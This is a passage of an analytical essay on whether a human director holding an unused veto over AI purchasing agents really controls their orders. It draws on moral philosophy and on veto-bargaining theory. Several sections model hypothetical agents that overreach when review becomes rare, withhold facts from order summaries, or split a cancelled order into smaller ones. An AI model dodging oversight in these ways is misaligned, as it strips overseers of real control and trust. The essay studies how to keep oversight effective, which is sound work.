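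Cyr and Tognazzini's *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* distinguishes what makes someone responsible from what merely accompanies responsibility. A fact can always accompany responsibility without producing it, much as a high thermometer reading accompanies a fever without making anyone ill. Similarly, perhaps every director in control would cancel a bad order, but they are in control because they now read the orders, know the trade and have a working button. This also fits how a company would check for control, since it can inspect the wiring and the director's reading habits but not events that never happened.

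Sartorio's account faces a harder problem in Frankfurt's own cases. Suppose a neuroscientist would have forced Frank to shoot if he had wavered. Then learning about five children would not have prevented the shooting. Clarke observes that, by the usual tests, the absence of children is therefore not a cause of the shooting, so Frank seems no more sensitive to reasons than Insensitive Frank. Sartorio answers that a cause needs only to make a contribution that its absence would not have made. For example, a soldier in an army with plenty of reserves helps win the war, even though the army would have won without that soldier.

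Franklin doubts that this helps. If Frank had lacked his reasons to shoot, their absence would have triggered the neuroscientist's intervention and so caused the shooting, just as lighting a fuse causes an explosion. Frank's actual reasons would then fail Sartorio's own test for being causes. Whittle (2018), in *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom*, also questions whether the account is consistent with Frankfurt's cases, which are the main reason for wanting such a theory.

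Sartorio (2018), in a second paper, *Replies to critics*, tentatively suggests that outside facts affect the causes of events in the world more than they affect the causes of choices. A conscientious driver named Randy sets off at a green light, partly because he hears no sirens. The lack of sirens would still be part of the cause if a neuroscientist stood ready to make him go. Later he daydreams, misses his turn and arrives late for work. Roadworks had closed the shorter route anyway, so missing the turn doesn't seem to have made him late.

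Whether or not this rescues Frank, it describes the attentive director whose button doesn't work well. The director's choice to let each order stand responds to the facts about the order, as Randy's choice at the light responds to the silence. But the delivery no longer depends on the director's choice, just as Randy's arrival time didn't depend on the turn.

### Competent people who don't look

Clarke also objects that some of a person's sensitivity to reasons may play no part in the actual causes of what they do. A negligent person can overlook a good reason, and would have overlooked many others that day, while being capable of noticing them. Clarke thinks this unused capacity is a central part of their freedom. The same could be true of an inattentive director who has 20 years in the trade and can spot forged invoices but never opens the list.

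Sartorio replies that a real capacity to respond to reasons will show up among the causes of what a person does. Suppose someone steps on another person's foot without noticing. If they would have done so even if the other person had yelled and a flashing sign had pointed at the foot, they don't seem able to respond to the reason not to step there. If shouts or signs would have stopped them, then they are responding partly to the absence of shouts and signs.

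This reply helps classify the director who never reads the orders but has an independent alarm. The alarm's silence is part of why that director leaves the orders alone, so the director is part of the actual sequence even without making a decision about any particular order. Attention therefore comes in degrees and can be narrow. A director with no alarm who would answer a worried call from the warehouse is attentive to whatever the warehouse would notice, which may include a damaged crate but probably not a bribe.

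The philosopher Michael McKenna would start with the director as a person, rather than with the process by which the director decides. Cyr and Tognazzini explain that Fischer and Ravizza had moved from agents to mechanisms because Jones can't do otherwise while Black stands by, but the process by which Jones decides can still respond to reasons. McKenna's 2013 chapter *Reasons-responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* argues instead for an agent-based theory, on which the person must be responsive. Such a theory has to explain how Jones can be responsive when Black would never let him act differently. One option, which *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* reports that McKenna allows, is to count Jones's dispositions as part of the actual sequence. Jones would then keep his responsiveness even though Black would prevent him from showing it.

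McKenna's approach makes the inattentive director look better than Fischer and Ravizza's does, because a person who never opens the list may still have excellent judgment. Since the director could have looked and would have understood what they saw, it is reasonable to hold them answerable for not looking, but this gives little support to the claim that they control the orders. Cyr and Tognazzini note that a hole-in-one may be possible for a golfer who lacks the ability to hit one. Likewise, a director who opens the list once a year might happen to find a bad order in time to cancel it, but the company couldn't count on this, however good the director's judgment is.

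### The four directors

The *attentive director with a live button* has a good claim to control. The objection applies to this director only if absences, such as the absence of a veto, can neither cause anything nor stand in any similar relation to outcomes. If that were true, it would also be hard to explain why anyone is ever responsible for neglect. This director still controls only whether each order stands.

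The *attentive director with a dead button* controls their own decisions but not the orders. The company can fix this quickly, since it only has to reconnect the button.

The objection succeeds against the *inattentive director with a live button* for nearly every order. This director has a real power, like the newspaper owner who would never kill a column, but the orders go out just as they do across town. The director can change that by starting to read them, though after a year of not looking, it may take a while to relearn what a normal order looks like.

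Having an *inattentive director with a dead button* is little different from having no director. This case is also the easiest to misjudge, because a technician who repairs the button will report that human oversight is working again, even though the director still isn't paying attention and the chance of stopping a bad order is still zero.

One person can move between these cases without anyone noticing. A director who read every order in the first month and then stopped has a good claim to have controlled the first 4,000 orders, but not the 68,000 that followed.

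## Not vetoing as an omission

The director who stopped reading after the first month did nothing about the next 68,000 orders. People would still say the director "let them through", which sounds like an action.

One way to make sense of that is to identify an omission with whatever the person was doing at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took "he did not pull the signal" to describe the world by contrast with how it might have been. On this view, if Anna takes a stroll when she should be watering her plant, the stroll can be the event that kills it.

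This has odd results at the distributor. The agents place 130 orders a day, so the cancellation window closes on about five of them during an hour's lunch. If failing to cancel an order were simply having lunch, all five failures would be the same failure, even if one order was ruinous and the others were fine. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke 2011) makes a similar objection to Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a simple omission, such as not raising a hand, consists in how the person's body actually moves. Suppose you promise a friend a swim at noon, go hiking instead, and turn to run when you meet a bear. The bear explains why you are running but not why you aren't swimming.

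Not vetoing doesn't seem to be an action, though it may result from one. *Deciding* to leave an order alone is a mental act, which a director may perform 130 times a day when reading the list but doesn't perform at all if they never open it.

### Deciding, overlooking and being unable

Suppose an order for 60,000 bearings goes through and costs the company a year's profit. The log records no cancellation, but it doesn't record whether the director decided against cancelling, never considered it, or couldn't have stopped the order.

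Clarke proposes three conditions that together give a person who decided not to act enough control to be responsible for the omission. The person must be responsible for the decision, must have had the power to intend the omitted act, and would have been able to do it had they intended to. A director who thinks the order is probably too large, but lets it stand to avoid an argument, meets all three if the veto button works. That director should answer for the order much as if they had signed it.

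A director who *overlooked* the order made no decision about it. Clarke's example is a man who plans to buy milk on the way home and forgets. Many philosophers think he can be responsible only if the lapse resulted from something he did earlier. Clarke is less sure, and suggests the man may be directly responsible for not buying the milk if nothing improper made him forget and he could still have formed the intention to buy it. But if the store had run out of milk, he is responsible at most for not trying to buy it.

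Some cases fall between overlooking an order and deciding to accept it. A novice surgeon intends to make a cut and, for a moment, does nothing. Similarly, a director might see the problem, mean to cancel the order after a meeting, and let the deadline pass. Better alarms would not have helped, because the director already knew about the problem.

The director with the disconnected button could not have cancelled, whether or not they considered it. Before asking whether this inability excuses them, we need to know whether failing to cancel could have caused the loss.

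### The gardener and the Queen

By a simple test, an omission caused an outcome if acting would have prevented it. Suppose a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. Watering them would have saved them, so by this test the gardener's omission caused their death. But the plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so her omission caused their death too. Sartorio calls this the Queen of England problem.

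At the distributor, the test picks out the director, but also the finance chief who could have frozen the company account and any burglar who could have cut the office's internet connection. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, use "egalitarian" for the idea that everything an outcome depends on is equally a cause of it. On that view, the director helped cause the loss, but so did many people who had nothing to do with purchasing.

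The test also needs adjusting for cancellations that may fail. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives David Lewis's version for events that involve chance, in which an effect depends on a cause if its chance would have been *much* lower without that cause. Suppose a cancellation works nine times in ten. If the director had tried to cancel the bearings, the chance of their arriving would have fallen from near certainty to 0.1, so not cancelling clearly passes the test. If the director had only reviewed the order, with the 0.324 chance of stopping a bad order calculated earlier, the chance of delivery would have fallen to 0.676. It is debatable whether that is "much lower", so not looking is less clearly a cause of the loss than not cancelling.

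Hart and Honoré required a causal omission to be abnormal, which excludes the Queen. *Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004) illustrates this with Flora, who regularly waters her neighbor's orchids as a favor and then stops. Her omission is abnormal, unlike that of the other neighbors, who never watered them. This condition gives the wrong result for a dormant veto. After 18 months without a cancellation, another day without one is normal, so the longer a director neglected the list, the weaker the case for calling the neglect a cause.

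Duties better explain which omissions we pick out as causes. Beebee discusses the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's example of a park ranger who fails to inspect a rotten tree, which falls and crushes some rare flowers. We pick out the ranger because inspecting trees is the ranger's job, even on the ranger's first day. We pick out the director because of the director's job in the same way. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, also use norms to explain which omissions people select as causes, drawing on experiments about unwatered plants. Criminal law in the English-speaking world has a comparable rule. According to Kleinig's *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*, it punishes a failure to act only if the person already had a legal duty to act, so a stranger may usually watch a child drown without committing a crime.

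Beebee accepts that norms describe how people talk about omissions, but denies that they determine what causes what. If they did, two people who disagreed about what a drug company should have foreseen would also have to disagree about whether its silence caused an injury. The distributor presents a further problem, because its director has a duty to cancel bad orders but not good ones. If silence is a cause only when it breaches a duty, the director's silence helps to cause the order for 60,000 bearings but not the sensible order for 600. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but someone who controls purchasing should control the good orders too.

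Accounts based on norms may also exclude real causes. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms based on double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing a result, are counterexamples to these accounts. For example, suppose an electromagnet holds a warehouse door shut, and the door opens when the current stops. The absence of current seems to be a cause of the door opening, even though it isn't abnormal and doesn't breach any norm.

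Beebee also considers replacing norms with a requirement that the missing act could easily have happened. This rules out the Queen as a cause, because she was never likely to water the plants. But it also rules out a director so negligent that there was no real prospect of a cancellation, which would mean that extreme negligence has no effects.

Beebee's solution is that omissions can explain things but don't cause them. An auditor can truthfully report that the company received 60,000 bearings *because* the director didn't cancel the order. The auditor mentions the director and not the Queen because readers want to know who failed to do their job. This kind of explanation seems to be all the company needs, except perhaps in court.

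*Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) discusses the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome, but that one person's failure to prevent a harm never relieves someone else of causal responsibility for it. On that view, a supplier who knowingly ships cracked bearings is still causally responsible for the resulting harm, even if the director had a veto and didn't use it. Stark asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should call omissions causes, since it could instead treat a failure to prevent harm as a separate ground of responsibility.

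### The sharks

Fischer and Ravizza's case *Sharks* concerns someone whose omission makes no difference to the outcome. John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes the child will drown without his help, and decides not to bother. Unknown to John, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza hold that John isn't responsible for not saving the child, although he may be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying.

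They reach this verdict with a two-stage test. First, what John actually does must come from his own reasons-responsive mechanism, as it apparently does. Second, the outcome must be sensitive to what he does, so that the child would have been saved if he had swum out and no other event had started a new chain of causes. John fails the second stage because of the sharks.

A director who lets the order for 60,000 bearings stand, unaware that the cancel button doesn't work, is in John's position. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this director isn't responsible for the delivery, but may be responsible for deciding not to cancel the order. The board could reasonably dismiss someone for that decision, because it was just as careless as if the button had worked. Making the director pay for the bearings would be harder to justify.

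Being unable to act doesn't always excuse someone. In a variant called *Sloth*, the water is safe, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would stop him from deciding to help if he seriously considered it. He never considers it. Clarke agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John can be responsible for not saving the child. Clarke argues that this is because John could have saved the child if he had intended to, whereas in *Sharks* even a determined attempt would have failed.

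In the version with the penned sharks, Fischer and Ravizza disregard the sharks because nobody released them. But Clarke thinks John is no more responsible there than in *Sharks*, and that it shouldn't matter whether a man opens the gate or an excited shark rams it.

This disagreement matters for a director whose agents would replace a cancelled order with ten smaller ones. The button works, but the bearings would have arrived even if the director had pressed it. If we ignore the replacement orders because the agents never had to place them, the director is responsible for the delivery. Clarke's view is more convincing here. It also avoids the question of whether the agents' response would be more like the man's choice or the shark's reflex. In a related example about a door that would lock if someone tried to leave, Clarke says the verdict shouldn't depend on whether a man or a machine would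 lock it.

Clarke's test can also count against a director. Suppose the cancel button doesn't work, but a technician watches for failed cancellations and would have cancelled the order by hand. The order would have stopped if the director had tried to cancel it, so the broken button doesn't excuse the director.

### Tracing the failure back

A person who can't prevent a harm may be responsible for that inability. In *Planted Sharks*, a case of Sartorio's that Clarke uses, a man releases sharks into the sea so that nobody will rescue a drowning child. The next day a child is drowning, and he can't help because of the sharks. He may still be responsible for not saving the child, because he put them there. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility *tracing*. It differs from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and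 is suitably placed to answer for it.

Suppose that in the fifth month the software vendor warns the director that an update will disconnect the cancel button unless the company renews its permissions. The director reads the subject line and deletes the message. In the eighteenth month, the director spots the order for 60,000 bearings and presses the button, but nothing happens. We can still hold the director responsible for this order, even though they did everything possible that day to stop it. They were responsible for deleting the message, the deletion led to the button's failure, and anyone who had read the subject line could have foreseen that a bad order might later get through.

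If the vendor had sent no warning and the director had no reason to suspect a fault, there would be nothing to trace the failure to. Clarke suggests that tracing plausibly requires that the person foresaw the later failure, or at least could reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

Gradual neglect is harder to judge. A director might skip the list one busy Tuesday, then skip it most Tuesdays, and then stop checking it. Skipping it the first time is harmless, and the director may not expect it to become a habit. By the time the danger is obvious, the habit may keep the director from thinking about it. Perhaps no single choice was both faulty and clearly connected to the later loss, but a series of small faults can still add up to negligence.

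If the earlier failure was also forgetting something, such as to schedule a test of the button, we have to trace that failure back too, and may never reach a decision. Clarke suggests that people can be directly responsible for not doing something even if they forgot to do it, which would avoid this regress. Tracing can also lead to someone else. If the previous director ignored the warning and then left, the current director is not to blame for the dead button.

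Even successful tracing doesn't show that the director had control at the time of the order. The man who released the sharks is to blame for the child's death partly because he gave up the power to prevent it. Similarly, a director who let the veto decay may be fully responsible for a ruinous order precisely because they no longer had control over it.

### Whether silence is consent

A director might accept that nobody caused or controlled anything by staying silent, and still say that silence authorized the orders. Simmons (1979) gives an example in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* in which silence clearly does this. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented, so the chairman may move the meeting and the members are obliged to attend.

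Simmons sets five conditions for taking silence as consent. The person must know that the situation calls for consent. They must have a definite and reasonable period for objecting, by means they understand, and it must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not be extremely harmful to the person who objects.

A director who reads the orders and has a working button can meet all five conditions. One who never opens the list fails the first, because knowing that orders go out every day isn't the same as knowing about a particular order. The 24-hour period may be too short even for a director who does look, since one who can spare only ten minutes a day for 130 orders has less than five seconds for each. The end of the period is also unclear if the screen shows 24 hours but suppliers ship after six hours.

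Simmons's example of an unreasonable way to object is a perfect back handspring. A veto button that doesn't work also fails the requirement that the way to object be reasonable, and a cancellation form that needs three signatures might. The condition about the consequences of objecting is less protective than it looks. Simmons says that being nervous about speaking to the chairman doesn't prevent silence from being consent, so a director who dreads an awkward call to a supplier still consents, though one who would lose their job for delaying a purchase may not. If the only way to stop one order is to halt all purchasing, the harm falls mainly on the company, whereas Simmons is concerned with harm to the person whose consent is in question.

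For Simmons, consent must also be intentional. Edward disputes this in *Unintentional Consent*, using the example of a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. The other members might well tell the daydreamer, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward suggests that consent may require only that people be responsible for their silence, as the daydreamer is for not listening. People can also agree in advance that silence will count as consent. A director's contract might state that any order not vetoed within 24 hours has the director's approval.

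Such a clause could settle who answers for an order, but calling the result consent hides the difference between a director who judged the order and one who was asleep. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* distinguishes *waiver*, in which someone knowingly and intentionally gives up a right, from *forfeiture*, which can happen just because they missed a deadline. The sleeping director has forfeited the chance to object. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) defends John Locke's political theory and suggests a compromise in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. At the distributor, a record showing that the director hadn't logged in for a year would rebut that presumption.

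The director may also argue that they would have approved all 72,000 orders if anyone had asked. Simmons distinguishes this from consent because it reveals only the person's attitude. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's mockery of a judge who had claimed that the whole kingdom gave its "virtual consent" to the laws. Bentham imagined a sultan of Morocco telling his subjects that they had the same privilege, because he made all their laws as their virtual representative.

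Even genuine consent may involve little control. Board members who let the chairman hold a meeting on Tuesday, for example, have consented to the day without choosing it.

### Answering without being at fault

Under tracing, nobody is responsible if the button failed without warning and everyone had behaved sensibly. Baum and colleagues think someone should still have to answer for the harm. They call this *strict moral answerability*. Tracing requires an earlier fault, whereas strict answerability requires only an earlier *opportunity* to take precautions.

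On their account, answering means giving reasons, and it needn't lead to blame. The director might justify the order by showing that it was sensible given what anyone knew, or excuse it by admitting that something went wrong and explaining why they couldn't reasonably have prevented it. A director who had tested the button every three months would have a good excuse if an update disabled it the day after a test. If the director can offer neither, blame may be appropriate.

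The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people aren't answerable if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The director may have had no chance to notice the dead button on the day of the order, but had 18 months to set up tests, alarms and a second way to cancel. Taking such precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against buying 60,000 bearings, even for someone who never imagined that order.

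The people whose interests the director's role protects can therefore demand an explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agents placed the order. The company that built the agents may also be answerable. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, so the director is no less responsible if the company is responsible too. Whether either must pay compensation is a separate question.

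Strict responsibility doesn't excuse neglect. Baum and colleagues treat skipped or careless inspection as an ordinary fault, so a director who never opened the list is blameworthy as well as answerable.

In their example of a professor whose AI agent manages her correspondence, they concede that her responsibility for a harmful message doesn't depend on whether she foresaw or controlled it. They say that delegating to an agent that handles dozens of items an hour is "precisely the renunciation of such control", and that if responsibility required that control, nobody would be responsible. They do think she can keep a more general kind of control by setting and revising the agent's agenda. But since they designed strict answerability to apply without control over individual acts, the fact that a director is answerable for an order is no evidence that the director controlled it.

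They also limit their account to a single person who supervises AI agents, and say it would need further work to cover cases where an institution is in charge. At the distributor, it isn't obvious whether the agents work for the director or for the company that employs the director. The pace of work also differs. The professor can't check dozens of items an hour without losing the benefit of having an agent, but the distributor's agents place only five or six orders an hour, so a director who never looks has given up control that a company could still practically keep.

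## Influence through anticipation

A director who never opens the order list could still affect what the company buys if the agents expect a veto and order differently as a result. Their expectation would be one of the actual causes of each order, so the objection that an unused veto causes nothing does not apply to this kind of influence.

In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, the political scientist Carl Friedrich (1937) explained why such influence is easy to miss. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, remarked in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich concluded that the public nonetheless had considerable influence, because officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move. They usually guessed right, so they rarely had to reverse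 course.

Friedrich called this the *rule of anticipated reactions*. If a person or group has forced at least one reversal, they probably also influence many other decisions in the same setting. The distributor's director has never forced a reversal. The director may still have influence, but Friedrich's rule gives no reason to infer it from an empty log.

This influence can also produce results nobody wanted. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to announce that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia because he feared the Liberal public would bring down the cabinet. Some people later blamed the war partly on that hesitation. Friedrich counts the public's effect on Grey as influence "of the most fatal sort". Purchasing agents could likewise conclude that the director dislikes large orders and leave the warehouse short of bearings before a strike,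 even though the director would gladly have bought 5,000 extra.

### Proposing what will just pass

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the standard model of a proposer who faces a veto. Their main example is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs the voters' approval. If the voters say no, they get a fallback that the law sets in advance. They can't hold out for the budget they like best, because only the superintendent can propose one.

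Suppose the distributor's agents propose how many bearings to buy this quarter. The status quo is 0, the director's ideal is 4,000 and the agents' ideal is 10,000. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal.

If the agents proposed 10, the director would veto the order, because accepting it would mean a loss of 6 and vetoing it a loss of only 4. The director will accept anything from 0 to 8, assuming that a tie goes to the agents. The agents want to get as close to 10 as possible, so they propose 8, and it passes. Without the veto they would have bought 10, so the veto changes the outcome even though the director never uses it.

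At 8, the director's loss is 4, the same as if the company had bought no bearings. The agents keep all the benefit of reaching a deal because they choose the proposal.

The influence also works in only one direction. If the director's ideal were 12, the agents would propose 10 and the director would accept, since a veto would leave the director worse off. American budget politics shows a similar asymmetry. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reports Kiewiet and McCubbins's finding that the veto gives presidents a lot of power to cut spending and much less to increase it.

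How much the agents can get depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is *s* and the director's ideal is a higher number *p*, the director will accept anything up to 2*p* − *s*. With a fallback of 0, the limit is 8. If a reserve contract guaranteed 2,000 bearings whatever happened, the limit would fall to 6. But if a veto would also make the company lose a customer, raising the director's loss from 4 to 6, the agents could get all 10.

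Romer and Rosenthal noticed that voters can therefore be better off if officials may raise some taxes without asking them, because the officials can no longer threaten voters with having no schools. Similarly, letting the agents buy 2,000 bearings without review could reduce their total purchases from 8,000 to 6,000.

Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy could often spend little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could still spend at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change made it much harder for officials to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no. Keeping a spare supplier on contract might likewise strengthen a company director's veto, even if the director never uses it.

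### When review becomes too rare

So far, the director has reviewed every order. Suppose instead that the director reviews each one with probability *q*, and that the agents know this.

If the agents propose 8, the proposal passes whether or not the director looks at it, and they lose 2. If they propose 10, the director sees and vetoes it with probability *q*, in which case they lose 10. Otherwise it passes unseen and they lose nothing. Their expected loss from proposing 10 is therefore 10*q*, which is less than 2 whenever *q* is below 0.2.

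| Chance of review | Agents propose | Proposals vetoed | Director's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0% | 4 |
| 25% | 8 | 0% | 4 |
| 19% | 10 | 19% | 5.62 |
| 5% | 10 | 5% | 5.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 6 |

A director who goes from reviewing every order to reviewing a quarter of them loses no influence. A further cut to 19% abruptly ends that influence, and the director begins to veto orders because the agents have stopped holding back. As review becomes rarer still, the vetoes disappear, but by then the director has almost no effect on the outcome. The change would probably be less sudden if the agents had only a rough idea of the review rate, *q*.

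Cameron and McCarty derive a threshold of the same form for a Congress that is unsure how strict the president is. Congress risks a veto if it thinks a strict president is unlikely enough, and with these figures the threshold would again be a probability of 0.2.

The agents' behavior depends on the chance that an excessive order gets stopped, which is lower than the chance that someone opens it. In the earlier four-step calculation, a director had a 0.324 chance of stopping a bad order. Although low, that would be enough to keep these agents at 8. The director who noticed only one problem in ten had a chance of about 0.065, which would be too low.

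The threshold of 0.2 also assumes that a veto is final. If the agents can simply try again, a veto deters them much less. Suppose a cancelled order causes a delay that leaves them 0.5 worse off, after which they can propose 8 and have it accepted. Being caught overreaching then leaves them only 2.5 worse off than getting away with it, so they gain by overreaching whenever *q* is below 0.8. If they lose nothing by trying again, even a very attentive director can't deter them. Agents that replace a cancelled gasket order with ten smaller ones are close to that position.

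A better fallback has a similar drawback. With 2,000 bearings guaranteed, the director would accept an order of at most 6,000, which is 4,000 fewer than the agents want. If they ordered 10,000 and the director vetoed it, they would end up 8,000 short, so they would take the risk whenever *q* was below 0.5. Agents that expect review would place smaller orders, but the company would need to review many more orders.

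### What the presidential record shows

In the version of the model where everyone knows what everyone else wants, nobody vetoes anything. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes doesn't measure how much power a veto gives. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) reports that 37 of 45 presidents had used the veto, but that doesn't mean Congress could ignore the other eight.

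Vetoes occur only when there is some uncertainty as well as disagreement. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* counts 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992, about 2% of the laws Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important laws under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress. These counts give major and minor vetoes equal weight. Harry Truman's vetoes of the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's major labor laws, and of a bill for the relief of one child's guardian each add one to the total. Similarly, if a director cancelled fifty duplicate orders, the number of cancellations would be a poor measure of their influence on purchasing.

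Cameron found better evidence in how the bills changed. When Congress revised and repassed a vetoed bill, its content commonly moved towards the president's position. Threats also seemed to work, and presidents made them constantly under divided government. In *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, Guenther and Kernell likewise found that bills reaching the president after a threat contained significant compromises, and that the Senate was more accommodating than the House.

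These results show that presidents can get concessions by using the veto or talking about it. They are weaker evidence about the veto's effect when a president does neither. Cameron thinks this effect may be considerable, but every president has had the veto, so there is no president without it for comparison.

Presidents can also use a veto to influence what Congress expects. In one of the models that Cameron and McCarty review, a president sometimes rejects a bill they would be willing to sign, in order to seem stricter and get a better bill next time. The director could do the same by cancelling a tolerable order in the first month. That might affect later orders more than reading carefully for 18 months would, since the agents may have no way to tell a director who reads carefully from one who is absent.

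### Three explanations for an empty log

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if the available evidence would look the same under either. The absence of vetoes in 72,000 orders fits at least three explanations. The agents may want what the director wants, they may want something else but expect a veto, or the director may have stopped looking and the agents may know it.

The log rules out some combinations of how often the agents overreached and how often the director stopped them. If the agents had overreached on all 72,000 orders and the director had stopped even 1% of those, there would have been about 720 cancellations. The log can't rule out occasional overreaching that an inattentive director missed.

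In the bearings example, the agents would propose 4, 8 or 10, depending on which explanation was true. An auditor usually can't tell which one is true from the order alone, because nobody has written down the director's ideal or what the agents would have bought without a veto. The auditor can learn more by changing something and seeing whether the orders change.

| | Now | Director's ideal falls to 3 | Fallback rises to 2 | Agents learn that review has stopped |
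|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share the director's aim | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents expect a veto | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Director absent, and agents know it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second column assumes that the agents learn about the director's new preference, and the third assumes that review is frequent enough to deter them with the higher fallback. Changing the director's known preferences shows whether the agents respond to them. Changing the fallback is a better test of deterrence, because agents that share the director's aim have no reason to care what would happen after a veto. Agents that just happened to want 4 would stay at 4 after either change.

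None of these tests shows whether the director is paying attention. Agents that believe the director is paying attention will propose 8 even if the director is asleep or the veto button has been broken for a year. To find out whether the director would stop a bad order, the company has to test the director as well, for example with a deliberately bad but harmless order.

Political scientists have looked for this kind of influence in a real organization, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States. Critics in the 1970s thought the commission was out of control, partly because Congress seldom held hearings about it. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, pointed out that hearings would also be rare if Congress had firm control. The more effective Congress's threat of sanctions, the "club behind the door", the less often Congress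 needs to carry it out.

They therefore compared the FTC's cases with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with the ratings that a liberal campaign group gave each senator, which alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, the more liberal the subcommittee was, the larger the share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and the smaller the share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. The full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), concluded that Congress had systematic influence over the commission.

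After the 1976 election, the subcommittee's membership changed almost completely. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and the commission couldn't adjust quickly because it already had many cases under way. In 1979 the Senate held critical hearings, and Congress began to halt investigations. On this reading, the conflict became public because the overseers' preferences changed faster than the agency could respond. Likewise, when a director suddenly starts cancelling orders, the reason may be that the director's preferences have changed, not that the agents have become worse.

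The study is less conclusive about anticipation than it first appears. According to an online summary titled *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories assume congressional control and illustrate how it might work, but don't show that we should expect it. A national consumer movement could also have influenced both the senators and the commission. And most of the disputed rules began with members of Congress or followed their urging, so the commission may have been following requests as much as avoiding punishment.

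The distributor can copy its agents and give each copy the same stock data but different information about the director. Researchers can't run a comparable experiment on the Senate of the 1970s.

### Waiting for complaints

The director can keep the chance of stopping a bad order above the threshold without inspecting orders personally. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In a *police patrol*, the legislature looks for problems itself. With a *fire alarm*, it makes it easy for people harmed by the agency to complain, and acts when they do. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, legislators would prefer fire alarms because interest groups bear the cost of monitoring and legislators spend their time on what their constituents care about.

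At the distributor, the warehouse staff could raise the alarm. Suppose the director reads 10% of orders, and the staff would object to half of all excessive quantities within the 24-hour window. If the director acts on everything that either method brings up, and the two are independent, the chance of stopping an excessive quantity is

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

which is well above 0.2. The director would keep influence over quantities while leaving nine orders in ten unread.

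The warehouse doesn't see prices, however, and a supplier who has overcharged the company has no reason to complain, so the chance of stopping an overpriced order would be only 10%. With the same stakes, the agents would hold back on quantity and overreach on price, so the director would influence only the quantity. Each party that can complain extends the veto's influence only to things it can see and has a reason to report.

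### Formal and real authority

Even a director who reads every order may not know enough to reject one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Someone with formal authority often lacks real authority because another person is better informed. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because any other choice could easily be worse.

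Suppose the director has a 10% chance of learning enough to judge a purchase, and the agents have a 90% chance. The director keeps formal authority over every purchase but has real authority over 10% of them. The agents have real authority over 81% (0.9 × 0.9), when they know enough and the director doesn't. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

Approving orders without understanding them can be sensible. If the agents' choices usually suit the company, a director who cancelled orders on a hunch would do more harm than good. Aghion and Tirole expect such approval most when a boss has too much to supervise or too little time to investigate, and a director with 130 orders a day and 24 hours to review each would have both problems. Knowing what bearings cost elsewhere would help this director more than reading more orders.

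In the simplest form of Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has no reason to moderate a proposal. A boss who knows enough will pick her own project whatever he recommends, and one who doesn't will accept his favorite. The director can't choose a different order, because a veto replaces the agents' order with the fallback. That makes overreaching riskier for the agents, but it also gives the director less authority than the boss in the model, even when the director is fully informed.

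They also show that subordinates may communicate less when their interests differ widely from the boss's, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule them. Withholding information is therefore a second way to anticipate a veto. If the director tends to cancel orders from new suppliers, the agents could use fewer new suppliers, or they could stop mentioning in the summary that a supplier is new. Either would keep the log empty, but only using fewer new suppliers would give the director any influence over what the company buys.

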